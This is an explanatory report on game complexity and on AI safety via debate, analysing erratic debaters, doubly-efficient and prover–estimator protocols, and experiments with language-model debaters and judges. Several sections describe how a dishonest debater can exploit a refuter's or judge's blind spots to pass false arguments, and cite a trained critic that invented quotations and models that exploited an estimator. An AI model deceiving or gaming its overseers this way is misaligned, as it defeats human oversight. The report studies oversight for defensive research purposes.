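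Semidefinite programming extends linear programming by requiring certain symmetric tables of variables to have no negative eigenvalues. *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, by Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, translates simple stochastic games into the question of whether such a program has a solution. Deciding that question exactly is therefore at least as hard as solving Condon's games, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it either. Solutions can require very large numbers, because a program can force each variable to be at least the square of the one before. Starting from 2, after 50 steps any solution contains a number with about 10¹⁵ binary digits.

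### Games with slightly random rewards

Smoothed analysis is one way to explain why strategy iteration is usually fast even though it takes exponential time in the worst case. It measures how long an algorithm takes on average after a little random noise is added to the worst input an adversary could choose.

Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, applied smoothed analysis to games without chance. An adversary picks the graph and a reward between −1 and 1 for every edge, and independent noise then changes each reward. Asadi and colleagues proved that a variant of strategy iteration takes polynomial expected time. The bound also depends on how concentrated the noise is, measured by its probability density. Noise spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01 has density 50, and halving the range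 doubles the density.

Noise helps because it makes near-ties between moves unlikely. If the best move at each vertex is clearly better than the others, a moderate discount factor is enough to identify it, and strategy iteration is fast with such a factor. The algorithm therefore restarts with discount factors of 0.63, 0.86, 0.95 and so on, each time dividing the distance from 1 by about 2.7.

An earlier group claimed a smoothed polynomial bound for mean-payoff games in 2011 but retracted it because of an error. A 2024 result covered only games in which every vertex has the same value, and it bounded the running time with high probability but not on average. The difference matters because the noise is drawn only once, so restarting the algorithm doesn't replace a bad draw. If one draw in a million led to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the average would exceed 10²⁴ steps.

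The result does not extend to games with chance. Even with one player and chance, strategy iteration can take more than polynomial time after smoothing, according to a 2023 result that Asadi and colleagues cite. As with Fearnley's slow examples for Howard's rule, the obstacle may be the algorithm rather than the games. The smoothed bound is also little help with parity games. In the example with priorities up to 50, scaling the largest reward down to 1 makes the smallest 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and any realistic noise would be much larger than that.

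### The status in December 2026

Asadi and Chatterjee wrote in November 2026 that the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games is "a major long-standing open problem". In October, Asadi and colleagues had described the same question for deterministic mean-payoff and discounted games in similar terms.

These statements appeared while AI companies were releasing mathematical results in large numbers. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to the newsletter thezvi, three were later withdrawn. Its survey of the release mentions no algorithm for parity, mean-payoff or simple stochastic games. Two of the results it does mention only sound related to these games. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns how closely an algorithm can approximate the best solution to a system of constraints,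 and "Parity is not in QAC⁰" concerns quantum circuits that test whether the number of ones in the input is odd.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the proofs without Lean versions could contain errors. At the time of the report, nobody had independently verified the claims. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that mathematicians still had to assess them.

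On 26 October, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and said that it had asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. The same announcement included the claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. That result would not settle Condon's question, since nobody has shown that simple stochastic games are NP-hard.

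The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern the size of arithmetic formulas and circuits for the permanent, and they don't settle whether simple stochastic games are in P either. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's proof passed automated checks but that, according to the company's documentation, no human mathematician had checked it.

Root.cz describes nine further OpenAI papers from 24 November and singles out two, on matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform. Faster matrix multiplication could in principle speed up each round of strategy iteration, which involves solving linear equations, but it would not reduce the number of rounds.

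## What an erratic debater does to the 2018 model of AI debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI proposed using a game of this kind to supervise AI systems that know more than the people who train them. They suggested training two AI debaters to argue with each other in front of a human judge. Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge names the winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning. After training, users can take a debater's answer without running the debate.

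The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

### The PSPACE argument

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power to find out what debate could achieve in principle. A debate with polynomially many turns is then a quantified Boolean formula played as a game, so every problem in PSPACE has a judge for which optimal play leads to the right answer.

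One of their examples is counting primes. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The claimant states a total and says how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, which also fixes the number in the upper half. The refuter picks the half whose count is wrong, and the claimant splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A claimant who says 82,026 can correctly report 43,390 primes in the lower half, but must then overstate the upper half by one. An optimal refuter picks the half containing the error at every split until only one number is left.

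The judge checks one number out of about a million. According to Irving and colleagues, one line of argument is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments if strong debaters chose it. They compare the judge to an amateur who watches one game between two Go professionals and concludes that the winner is probably the better player.

The method needs a question with a definite answer at every step. In a debate about a random process, a dishonest claimant can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely. Fixing the random bits in advance restores the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real debaters could learn to play the resulting game.

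The theorem also assumes that the judge makes no errors and that both debaters play optimally. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong. Irving and colleagues wrote that no practical system can play optimally, and expected that theorists could study approximately optimal play by adding randomness to the model.

### A debater who slips

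The simplest way to add randomness to the 2018 model is to make one debater erratic. An erratic debater tries to win, but at each move, with probability ε (the slip rate), it chooses uniformly at random among the legal moves. The calculations for erratic debaters in this section are this report's own.

On a graph, the change takes one new chance vertex in front of each of the erratic player's vertices. With probability 1 − ε, the new vertex passes the token to the player, who moves as usual. With probability ε, it sends the token to a random successor. If the refuter is erratic and can move to positions with values x and y, the value at that vertex changes from min(x, y) to

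(1 − ε) × min(x, y) + ε × (x + y)/2.

An explicit debate with slips is therefore a stochastic game, and adding a few coin flips per vertex turns it into one of Condon's simple stochastic games. The problem of comparing its value with a threshold is in NP ∩ coNP at any slip rate. If the refuter always moves at random, linear programming solves the game in polynomial time.

A succinct debate with slips is still in PSPACE, because a computer can search the tree depth first and take weighted averages. When a quantified formula is true, the claimant wins with probability 1 however the refuter plays. When it is false and the refuter sets k variables, the refuter makes every winning choice with probability at least (1 − ε/2)^k, since a random choice between two options is right half the time, so the claimant's value is below 1. Deciding whether the claimant's value is exactly 1 is therefore PSPACE-complete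 at every slip rate.

The four-vertex game from the section on Condon shows the effect on a value. There the claimant moves from a to b, where a coin leads to the 1-sink or to d. At d the refuter should move to c, which gives an even chance, and not back to a. With an erratic refuter, the equations are

- a = b = (1 + d)/2
- c = 1/2
- d = (1 − ε)/2 + ε(a + 1/2)/2

and the solution is a = (6 − ε)/(8 − 2ε) and d = 2/(4 − ε). The value of a rises from 3/4 for an optimal refuter to 5/6 for a random one. At a slip rate of 10% it is still only 0.756. But the value of d, which was exactly 1/2, exceeds 1/2 at every positive slip rate, so the answer to Condon's question at d changes from no to yes as soon as the refuter slips at all.

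These values assume that erratic players know their own slip rate and plan for it. Suppose a refuter can choose between a line that needs 20 correct moves in a row to win and a lottery that wins 60% of the time. Without slips, the long line always wins. At a slip rate of 10%, it wins about 36% of the time, so the refuter should take the lottery.

### Slips over twenty rounds

In the prime-counting debate, suppose the claimed total is false and the claimant gives a true count for one half in every round. An erratic refuter picks the false half with probability 1 − ε/2. If the refuter picks the true half, the rest of the debate concerns a true count, so a claimant who makes no mistakes is sure to win. The refuter must therefore pick correctly in all 20 rounds to expose the lie, which happens with probability (1 − ε/2)²⁰.

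An erratic claimant does worse, because nearly every count it could state at random is wrong. Since the two halves must add up to the total, a slip almost always makes both halves false, and the refuter can pick either one. A claimant with a true total beats an optimal refuter only if it gets through all 20 rounds without a slip, which has probability (1 − ε)²⁰.

| Slip rate ε | Erratic refuter exposes a false total | Erratic claimant wins with a true total | Margin if both are erratic |
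|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1 | about one in a million | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. If both debaters slip, a true count leads to a false one with probability ε in each round, and a false count leads to a true one with probability (1 − ε)ε/2. Each round therefore multiplies the margin by 1 − ε − (1 − ε)ε/2, which equals (1 − ε)(1 − ε/2). At a slip rate of 10%, the claimant wins about 34% of debates with a true total and 30% of those with a false one.

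Irving and colleagues wanted debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger claimant might tell lies the refuter can't refute. They suggested using the same neural network for both. In this debate, though, equal slip rates hurt a truthful claimant more than a truthful refuter, because the claimant has to produce numbers while the refuter only chooses between two halves.

Other debate formats distribute the risk differently. In one format from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the refuter points to a faulty step. If pointing counts as a single move, a refuter with a slip rate of 10% exposes a lie 90% of the time. But a truthful claimant who slips once in a million statements gets all 2²⁰ steps right only 35% of the time.

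Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a debate that follows a path through a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, from the output back to one input bit, which the judge then checks. The refuter points to a false input at each "and" gate, and the claimant to a true input at each "or" gate. Each move is a choice between two options, so a slip is harmless at least half the time. Suppose the circuit is 20 gates deep and the two kinds of gate alternate, so each debater moves ten times. At a slip rate of 10%, the debater who is right avoids every harmful slip with probability at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The claimant therefore wins at least about 60% of debates when the output is true and at most about 40% when it is false. The margin is therefore at least 0.19, compared with 0.04 for the prime-counting debate.

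### A bound on the damage

In any debate, the number of moves limits how much slips can matter. Suppose an erratic refuter makes at most k moves and tries to follow a strategy that would be optimal without slips. The probability of at least one slip is at most kε, and without a slip the refuter plays optimally. Slips can therefore raise the claimant's probability of winning by at most kε. They can't lower it, because no strategy is better for the refuter than optimal play. By the same argument, slips by an erratic claimant who makes at most k moves lower the claimant's probability of winning by at most kε.

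With 20 moves and a slip rate of 1%, the bound is 0.2. The actual changes in the prime-counting debate are 0.10 for an erratic refuter and 0.18 for an erratic claimant. If play can loop, the expected number of moves can replace k.

A debate whose value was originally 0 or 1 stays on the correct side of 1/2 as long as kε, the erratic player's number of moves times its slip rate, is below 1/2. If each round halves the disputed computation, even 2⁵⁰ steps take only 50 rounds, so the bound allows slip rates below 1%. With 1,000 moves by the erratic player, the bound would require a slip rate below one in 2,000.

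Longer debates also favour a liar who faces an erratic refuter. At a slip rate of 1%, the claimant wins with a false total in about 10% of 20-round debates and 39% of 100-round debates. Irving and colleagues noted a similar incentive in Go, where a player who is behind starts risky fights because only winning counts. They suggested that judges could award scores on a scale, which would penalise risky moves that worsen the average result.

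*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) reports a related effect in a different model, where the debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments. Because of these errors, further arguments can lead the debaters away from the truth, when they would otherwise bring them closer to it. Less argumentative strategies then do better in long debates.

### Repetition and evidence

When the refuter is the only debater who slips, a claimant with a true total never loses, so a single loss proves that the total is false. At a slip rate of 10%, seven independent debates expose a false total with probability above 95%. If the refuter plays at random, reaching the same probability takes about 3.1 million debates.

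A claimant's win is much weaker evidence that the total is true when the refuter is erratic. Suppose an observer considers a true and a false total equally likely and then sees the claimant win one debate. If the refuter's slip rate is 1%, the probability that the total is true should rise from 50% to 91%. At 10% it should rise to only 61%, and with a random refuter it should stay at 50% to six decimal places. The comparison with Go professionals therefore works only if the loser was also playing well.

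When both debaters slip, neither a win nor a loss proves whether the total is true, and taking a majority vote over many debates can make a true total more likely to be rejected. At a slip rate of 1%, the claimant wins 83% of debates with a true total and 9% with a false one, so the majority of eleven debates is right more than 99% of the time. At 10%, the claimant wins only 34% of debates with a true total and 30% with a false one, so a majority vote over a large number of debates would almost always reject even a true total. A judge who knew the slip rates could instead test whether the claimant's share of wins was closer to 34% or to 30%, but would need about 1,200 debates to reduce the chance of error to 5%.

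A refuter's chance of succeeding by guessing depends on how the claim is built. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose the claimant says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the claimant has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A refuter who picks one of the 66 at random finds a false report more than a quarter of the time.

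Li and colleagues measure this with a number ρ, which approaches 4 for a two-thirds majority and is n for a claim that needs all of its n parts to be true. If every claim in a debate d levels deep has a value of at most ρ, a refuter who samples with suitable probabilities catches a lie with probability at least ρ^−d. The prime-counting debate has ρ = 2 and d = 20, so the bound is 2⁻²⁰, the last entry in the table's first column of results.

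They also prove that no sampling method does much better in general. If the only way to test a sub-claim is to ask the judge, being right 95% of the time takes at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions, or about 940,000 for 20 halvings. A refuter who can recognise the false half doesn't need that many. Nor does the random refuter in the sum-check protocol or in the debates of Condon and colleagues, where the encoding spreads each error over most of the possible questions.

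### When a coin decides who moves

If a position offers the refuter two moves, a random slip has a 1/2 chance of choosing the one the claimant would prefer. A refuter with slip rate ε therefore does exactly as well as one who hands each move to the claimant with probability ε/2.

Bahmani, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Games with Randomised Control*, study games in which a coin decides who controls each vertex of a graph. In the traditional version, called a random-turn game, the coin is tossed again at every visit. When both debaters are erratic and each position has two moves, their debate is a random-turn game in which the coin favours the debater who owns the vertex.

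Bahmani and colleagues introduce two further versions. In one, a toss at the first visit to a vertex decides who controls it for the rest of the game. In the other, tosses made before play begins decide who controls each vertex, and both players see the results.

In the example, the start vertex leads to u or w, each of which leads to a target or back to the start. The claimant tries to reach the target, and all coins are fair.

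| When the coin decides | Claimant's probability of winning | Finding this probability in general |
|---|---|---|
| At every visit | 1 | Threshold question in NP ∩ coNP |
| At the first visit only | 5/8 | Threshold question PSPACE-complete |
| Before play begins | 1/2 | Exact value #P-complete |

If the coin is tossed at every visit, the claimant eventually controls u or w and moves to the target. If it is tossed for each vertex before play begins, the claimant wins by controlling at least two of the three vertices, which happens with probability 1/2.

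The remaining case depends on who controls the start. If the claimant controls it, they can try u and, if that fails, w, so they win with probability 3/4. If the refuter controls it, they must choose between u and w before knowing who will control either. The claimant gets the chosen vertex with probability 1/2, and otherwise the refuter can circle forever. The claimant's overall chance of winning is the average of 3/4 and 1/2, which is 5/8. Deciding in advance who controls each vertex helps the refuter, who can then see which vertex is safe.

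In the first-visit version, a position must record who controls each visited vertex. A graph with n vertices has 3ⁿ possible records, and the game becomes PSPACE-complete even though the input lists the whole graph. In the hardness proof, the route through the graph records the settings of a formula's variables, as in dynamic graph reliability. If the formula is true, the claimant can later move to an unvisited vertex and get a new toss there. If it is false, the refuter can force the claimant back to a vertex the refuter already controls.

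In the version with all the tosses in advance, about 74,000 random assignments are enough to estimate the claimant's probability to within 0.005 with 95% confidence. On graphs with 20 vertices, Bahmani and colleagues needed more than an hour to go through all 2²⁰ assignments, while sampling 100,000 of them gave comparable accuracy in about six minutes.

### Blind spots that an opponent can exploit

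The calculations for the prime-counting debate assume that mistakes are independent. A trained system's mistakes may be more regular. A refuter that overlooks a certain kind of error once will probably overlook it again, which is closer to Bahmani and colleagues' two new versions.

In the four-vertex game, suppose that with probability ε/2 the refuter has a permanent blind spot at d and always moves from there back to a. In that case, the claimant can go round the loop until the coin at b leads to the 1-sink, and so wins with probability 1. The overall value of a becomes 3/4 + ε/8. For small slip rates, this is twice the increase that independent slips cause. Making errors permanent can also help the refuter, as in the game with u and w, where the claimant can't keep returning to a vertex for a better toss.

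Repeated debates are no longer independent either. If the refuter misses the same false half every time, seven debates expose the lie no more often than one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make the related point that existing protocols such as debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

The greatest danger comes from a claimant who knows the refuter's blind spots in advance. At a slip rate of 1%, a false argument with 20 halvings gets past the refuter about 10% of the time. But if the claimant can choose among 30 such arguments, and each has an independent 10% chance of hitting a blind spot, the chance that at least one works is 95%. The bound kε does not apply because it assumes that the claimant can't foresee the slips and exploit them.

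Irving and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem in their experiment. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six pixels to the judge, an image classifier. One debater had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the debates.

The debaters chose their pixels by simulating 10,000 games before each move, so their play was somewhat noisy. The liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed, so lucky runs favoured the liar. Irving and colleagues reduced this advantage by averaging three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest debater's share of wins fell to 87.7%.

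A dishonest claimant may not even need to know the refuter's weaknesses. *Debate update* describes long arguments with a few flawed steps, where neither debater knows which steps are flawed. The refuter knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which half of the argument contains a flaw. On such an argument, an otherwise very capable refuter may do no better than chance.

Irving and colleagues suggest using one network for both debaters, which equalises their general ability but may also give them the same blind spots. If so, the refuter is likely to miss the claimant's accidental errors. Slip rates can also change during training. Irving and colleagues warn of a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater who starts lying again. A slip rate measured while both debaters were honest would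 not predict this.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that a winning strategy is useful only if the debaters can learn it. In their model, the debaters have to work out the judge's rules from the verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers. The debaters' mistakes therefore come from what they haven't yet learned, so those mistakes need not be independent from one debate to the next.

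Errors by the judge make learning even harder. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that both the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have identified systematic human error as a weak point of debate. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for every constant d above 1, some learning problems can be learned with at most d mistakes when every verdict is correct, but force any learner to make on the order of d × k mistakes when k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus a term that grows with the square root of k.

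## Debate protocols and experiments with weak or noisy debaters, 2023–2026

The 2018 model assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Two later protocols require less, and since 2023 researchers have also run debates between language models of different strengths. Neither protocol's theorem covers debaters who slip at random, so the slip figures below are new calculations that apply the previous section's erratic debater to each protocol's rules.

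### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set two goals. An honest debater should need little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge should need a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. They treat human judgement as a black box, which rules out the sum-check protocol, and rely on competition between the debaters instead.

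The simplest version uses the earlier format in which the refuter points to a faulty step and the judge checks it. Human judgements are often uncertain, though. Suppose a review of research on caffeine and learning has to decide whether a certain study is flawed, and three raters in four would say that it is. A second version of the protocol handles such cases. It goes through the computation one bit at a time:

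1. The claimant states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop the whole-number part, and the bit is 1 if the result is no larger than the stated probability.
3. The refuter may stop the debate if the stated probability looks wrong. The judge then puts the question to many raters, and the claimant wins if their answers roughly match it.
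4. If the refuter never stops the debate, the last bit decides the winner.

The theorem requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probabilities of the human answers change by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. The claimant can then win with probability at least 3/5 if the statement is true, and the refuter can keep that probability to at most 2/5 if it is false. The number of ratings grows with K² and does not depend on the number of steps T, but with the published constants, each check still needs about 20 million ratings when K = 1.

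With K = 1, the proof allows each probability an honest claimant states to be off by up to 1/1,200. Errors this small are harmless even if they are all in the same direction, because the Lipschitz condition covers any pattern of small changes. The proof also allows a larger error with probability at most 1/(50T) per round, or 2% over the whole debate.

An erratic debater makes occasional large errors, so it meets this condition only if its slip rate is far below 1/T. For a computation of 1,000 steps, it can make at most one large error per 50,000 rounds. A claimant who states a random probability in one round out of a hundred completes about four such debates in 100,000 without a slip.

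The refuter chooses between stopping and continuing, and a slip picks "stop" half the time. At a slip rate of 1%, the refuter stops without cause in 99.3% of debates. A claimant with a false answer can exploit this by stating every probability honestly and waiting for a mistaken stop. The judge then finds the stated probability accurate, and the claimant wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debaters with only an approximately correct model of human judgement would be good enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends proofs with a single claimant to computations that consult a black box, which removes the refuter and therefore the refuter's errors.

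### Prover–estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate requires the claimant to write out the whole argument. A debate that splits a claim into parts and follows only one is much shorter, but it is vulnerable to the hidden flaws described in the previous section. Suppose x is the product of two large primes and the claimant says x is prime. The claimant divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to show that x is not prime, but neither can find the factors, so the refuter does not know which interval to attack.

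*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the refuter, here called the estimator, a different task. The estimator says how likely each part is to be true, and the claimant has to show that one of these estimates is wrong:

1. The claimant answers the question, and the estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The claimant says whether the latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
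3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities settles what they imply for the claim itself. The claimant gains if the result differs from the earlier estimate in the predicted direction, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. The claimant picks a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. At the lowest level, human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

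If one of the q subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being false. The claimant will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 1/q, so it gains very little.

A truthful claimant needs two further conditions. The first, provability, is that the claimant can answer every question in the breakdown, except on a small share of inputs. The second, stability, is that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρδ, however the errors coincide. Li and colleagues use the same ρ for random sampling. The July 2026 version corrects an earlier definition of stability that had led to an error in the main theorem.

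For a debate with d levels, the theorem guarantees a truthful claimant an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against any claimant, some estimator can limit the average reward to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of inputs answered correctly, plus an arbitrarily small η. Only the first guarantee requires stability. A correct argument may therefore lose if it depends on every detail being right, but a false argument gains no advantage from depending on every detail.

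Suppose every claim rests on the majority of nine studies and six support it. Two of the six would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ = 3. In a debate with three levels, the truthful claimant's reward is at least 1/81. In an ordinary recursive debate, a refuter who attacked random subclaims would find a single flaw in one of every 729 debates, on average. The better margin requires a lot of computation, because the bound on the estimator's work contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is about 1.2 billion for nine subclaims.

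The estimator's estimates must be good enough that the claimant cannot, on average, tell them from the truth, but the estimator does not have to find the flaw. Irving explains that the theorem assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. The theorem does not cover an estimator that is much weaker than the claimant or one that often makes mistakes.

In the example, suppose a slip at the lowest level gives each of the nine subclaims a random probability. A claimant who knows the answers picks the worst estimate, which is off by 0.9 on average. At a slip rate of 2%, this adds 0.018 to the average reward per debate, more than the 1/81 (about 0.012) that the theorem guarantees for telling the truth. A truthful claimant can gain the same amount, so honesty may still be the best strategy. But developers could no longer infer from a high average reward that the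 claimant's answers were right, and supporting that inference is one of the theorem's intended uses.

Scattered errors are worse for the claimant than concentrated ones. A claimant who gets everything wrong on 1% of inputs and everything right on the rest can satisfy the provability condition. But if each answer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claimant gets all 729 lowest-level answers right on fewer than one input in 1,000.

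Training may not produce the strategies in the theorem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover–estimator games. The models ended up exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or playing in ways that conveyed no information. An opponent can learn to exploit a weakness only if it recurs, so the estimator's errors look systematic.

### Debate and the single adviser

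The first experiments with language models compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had two debaters defend opposite answers to reading-comprehension questions whose source text the judge could not see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added questions about mathematics, coding, logic and images.

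Judges were more accurate with debate in both studies, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, since the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. On the reading questions, debate was no better than letting the judge read the text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage in such experiments shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Part of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

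Both studies also found signs that better debaters help the judge. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the best. According to *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, this raised the judge's accuracy. But both debaters improved together, so the result does not show what happens when only one is weak.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, paired judges and debaters of many strengths and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, judge ratings rose as models became more capable, but debater ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected the flat debater ratings because one debater argues for the truth and the other against it. Results were similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth, BoolQ, both judge and debater ratings were mostly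 flat.

They used the fitted scores to estimate how often a chain of judges, each checking the next, could oversee a model 400 points stronger in general ability. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games. These ratings compare judges with debaters, so they don't measure the errors a weak debater makes against a strong one.

A debater can also be weak on only one side of a question. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' beliefs about subjective questions and then had them debate. The models argued more persuasively for the answers they already favoured. This weakness is systematic and could harm an honest debater when the model playing that role doesn't believe the true answer.

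### Stronger and weaker critics

Elasky and colleagues tested a format in which a proposer solves a problem and argues for the solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an assigned answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In the baseline, the same proposer argued without a critic.

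The next table shows the share of problems each model solved alone and the change in the judge's macro-F1 when a critic took part. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved by debater | Solved by judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
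| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The effects in the second and third rows are not significant. In the first row, a simpler prompt reduced the gain to 7.3 points. The critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. When the two were about equally good, the judge gained nothing and checked the solution less often. Elasky and colleagues regard this pattern as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

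A critic's average score does not show whether its errors are random, so it does not show whether repeating the debate would correct them. In all five pairings, the debaters and judge came from the same model family, which makes shared errors more likely. A reader suggested in the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?* that such a critic might miss the same mistakes as the judge. The experimenters thought this plausible and planned to test critics from other families.

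*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives a clearer example of systematic error, which extra debates would not average out. The experiment trained models by reinforcement learning on a judge's verdicts, in debates of one, two or three turns. With a weakened judge, three turns worked best and a proposer with no critic did worst. But one critic stopped examining the mathematics and routinely invented quotations or claimed that the proposer had misread the question.

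### Choosing arguments at random

Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* comes close to testing a random player. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Qwen3.6-35B judged every resulting debate. The researchers could then vary each side's skill separately. An unoptimised critic uses one of its 50 critiques at random, while an optimised critic draws ten and uses the one that most lowers the proposer's chance of winning.

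When the proposer selected solutions to please the judge and there was no critic, it won more often on the programming questions but was less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this. The random critic and the optimised critic led to the same accuracy, within the margin of error. Arcadia Alignment leaves open whether optimising the critic helps, because the sample was too small to detect a modest benefit and the proposer may not have been optimised hard enough to need a better critic.

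The apparent conflict with the theory, in which random refuters can be almost useless, may come from the options each player had. This critic chose at random among 50 arguments by a capable model, most of which may have been worth making, whereas a random refuter in the prime-counting debate usually picks a half with no error in it. The critic also had a systematic fault that better selection could not remove. With its reasoning mode off, it often reported several nonexistent flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

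The prover–estimator paper recommends updating the estimator several times for every update of the claimant, so that the claimant always trains against a nearly optimal reply. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable gain from improving the critic, but it optimised by selecting from samples instead of training models. A fixed critic might be enough for selection on this scale but fail over a long training run, in which a proposer has time to learn how the critic tends to respond.

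*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* varies the agents' skill from optimal to random play. The judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells and must classify the image. A quantiliser controls how well the agents choose those cells by picking at random from the top fraction of options. The tests used six versions of three standard image datasets and a judge trained on random cells.

As the agents became more skilled, a lone consultant's answers became less accurate on all six versions, by between 3.1% and 22.8%, while debate's accuracy stayed about the same. At full skill, debate beat consultancy by 4.8% to 22.9%, but debate's best accuracy was at most 2.9% higher than that of a consultant with no skill in choosing cells.

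Random choices did little damage because the judge had learned from random cells, and because a random cell, unlike a random step in a long computation, usually contains some useful information. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the judge named the right digit 60.6% of the time from four random cells.

A quantiliser also differs from an erratic debater, because it makes every choice somewhat worse instead of spoiling only a few.

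### An experiment that would isolate random play

None of these experiments makes one language model err at a known rate while its opponent plays at full strength. Such a test would need moves that a program can replace with random ones, since it is unclear what a random move would be in free text.

One option is a shorter version of the prime-counting debate, in which the players dispute the total of 1,024 numbers over ten splits. A program plays the lying claimant and keeps one subtotal true at every split, while a language model plays the refuter. A second program checks the last number, so the judge makes no errors. At each turn, with probability ε, a coin toss replaces the model's choice.

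As in the previous section, a model that makes no errors of its own should expose the lie with probability (1 − ε/2)¹⁰, which is 95% at a slip rate ε of 1%, 60% at 10% and 0.1% when every choice is random. Running 500 disputes at each rate would estimate these probabilities with a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. Runs without coin tosses would show how often the model errs on its own.

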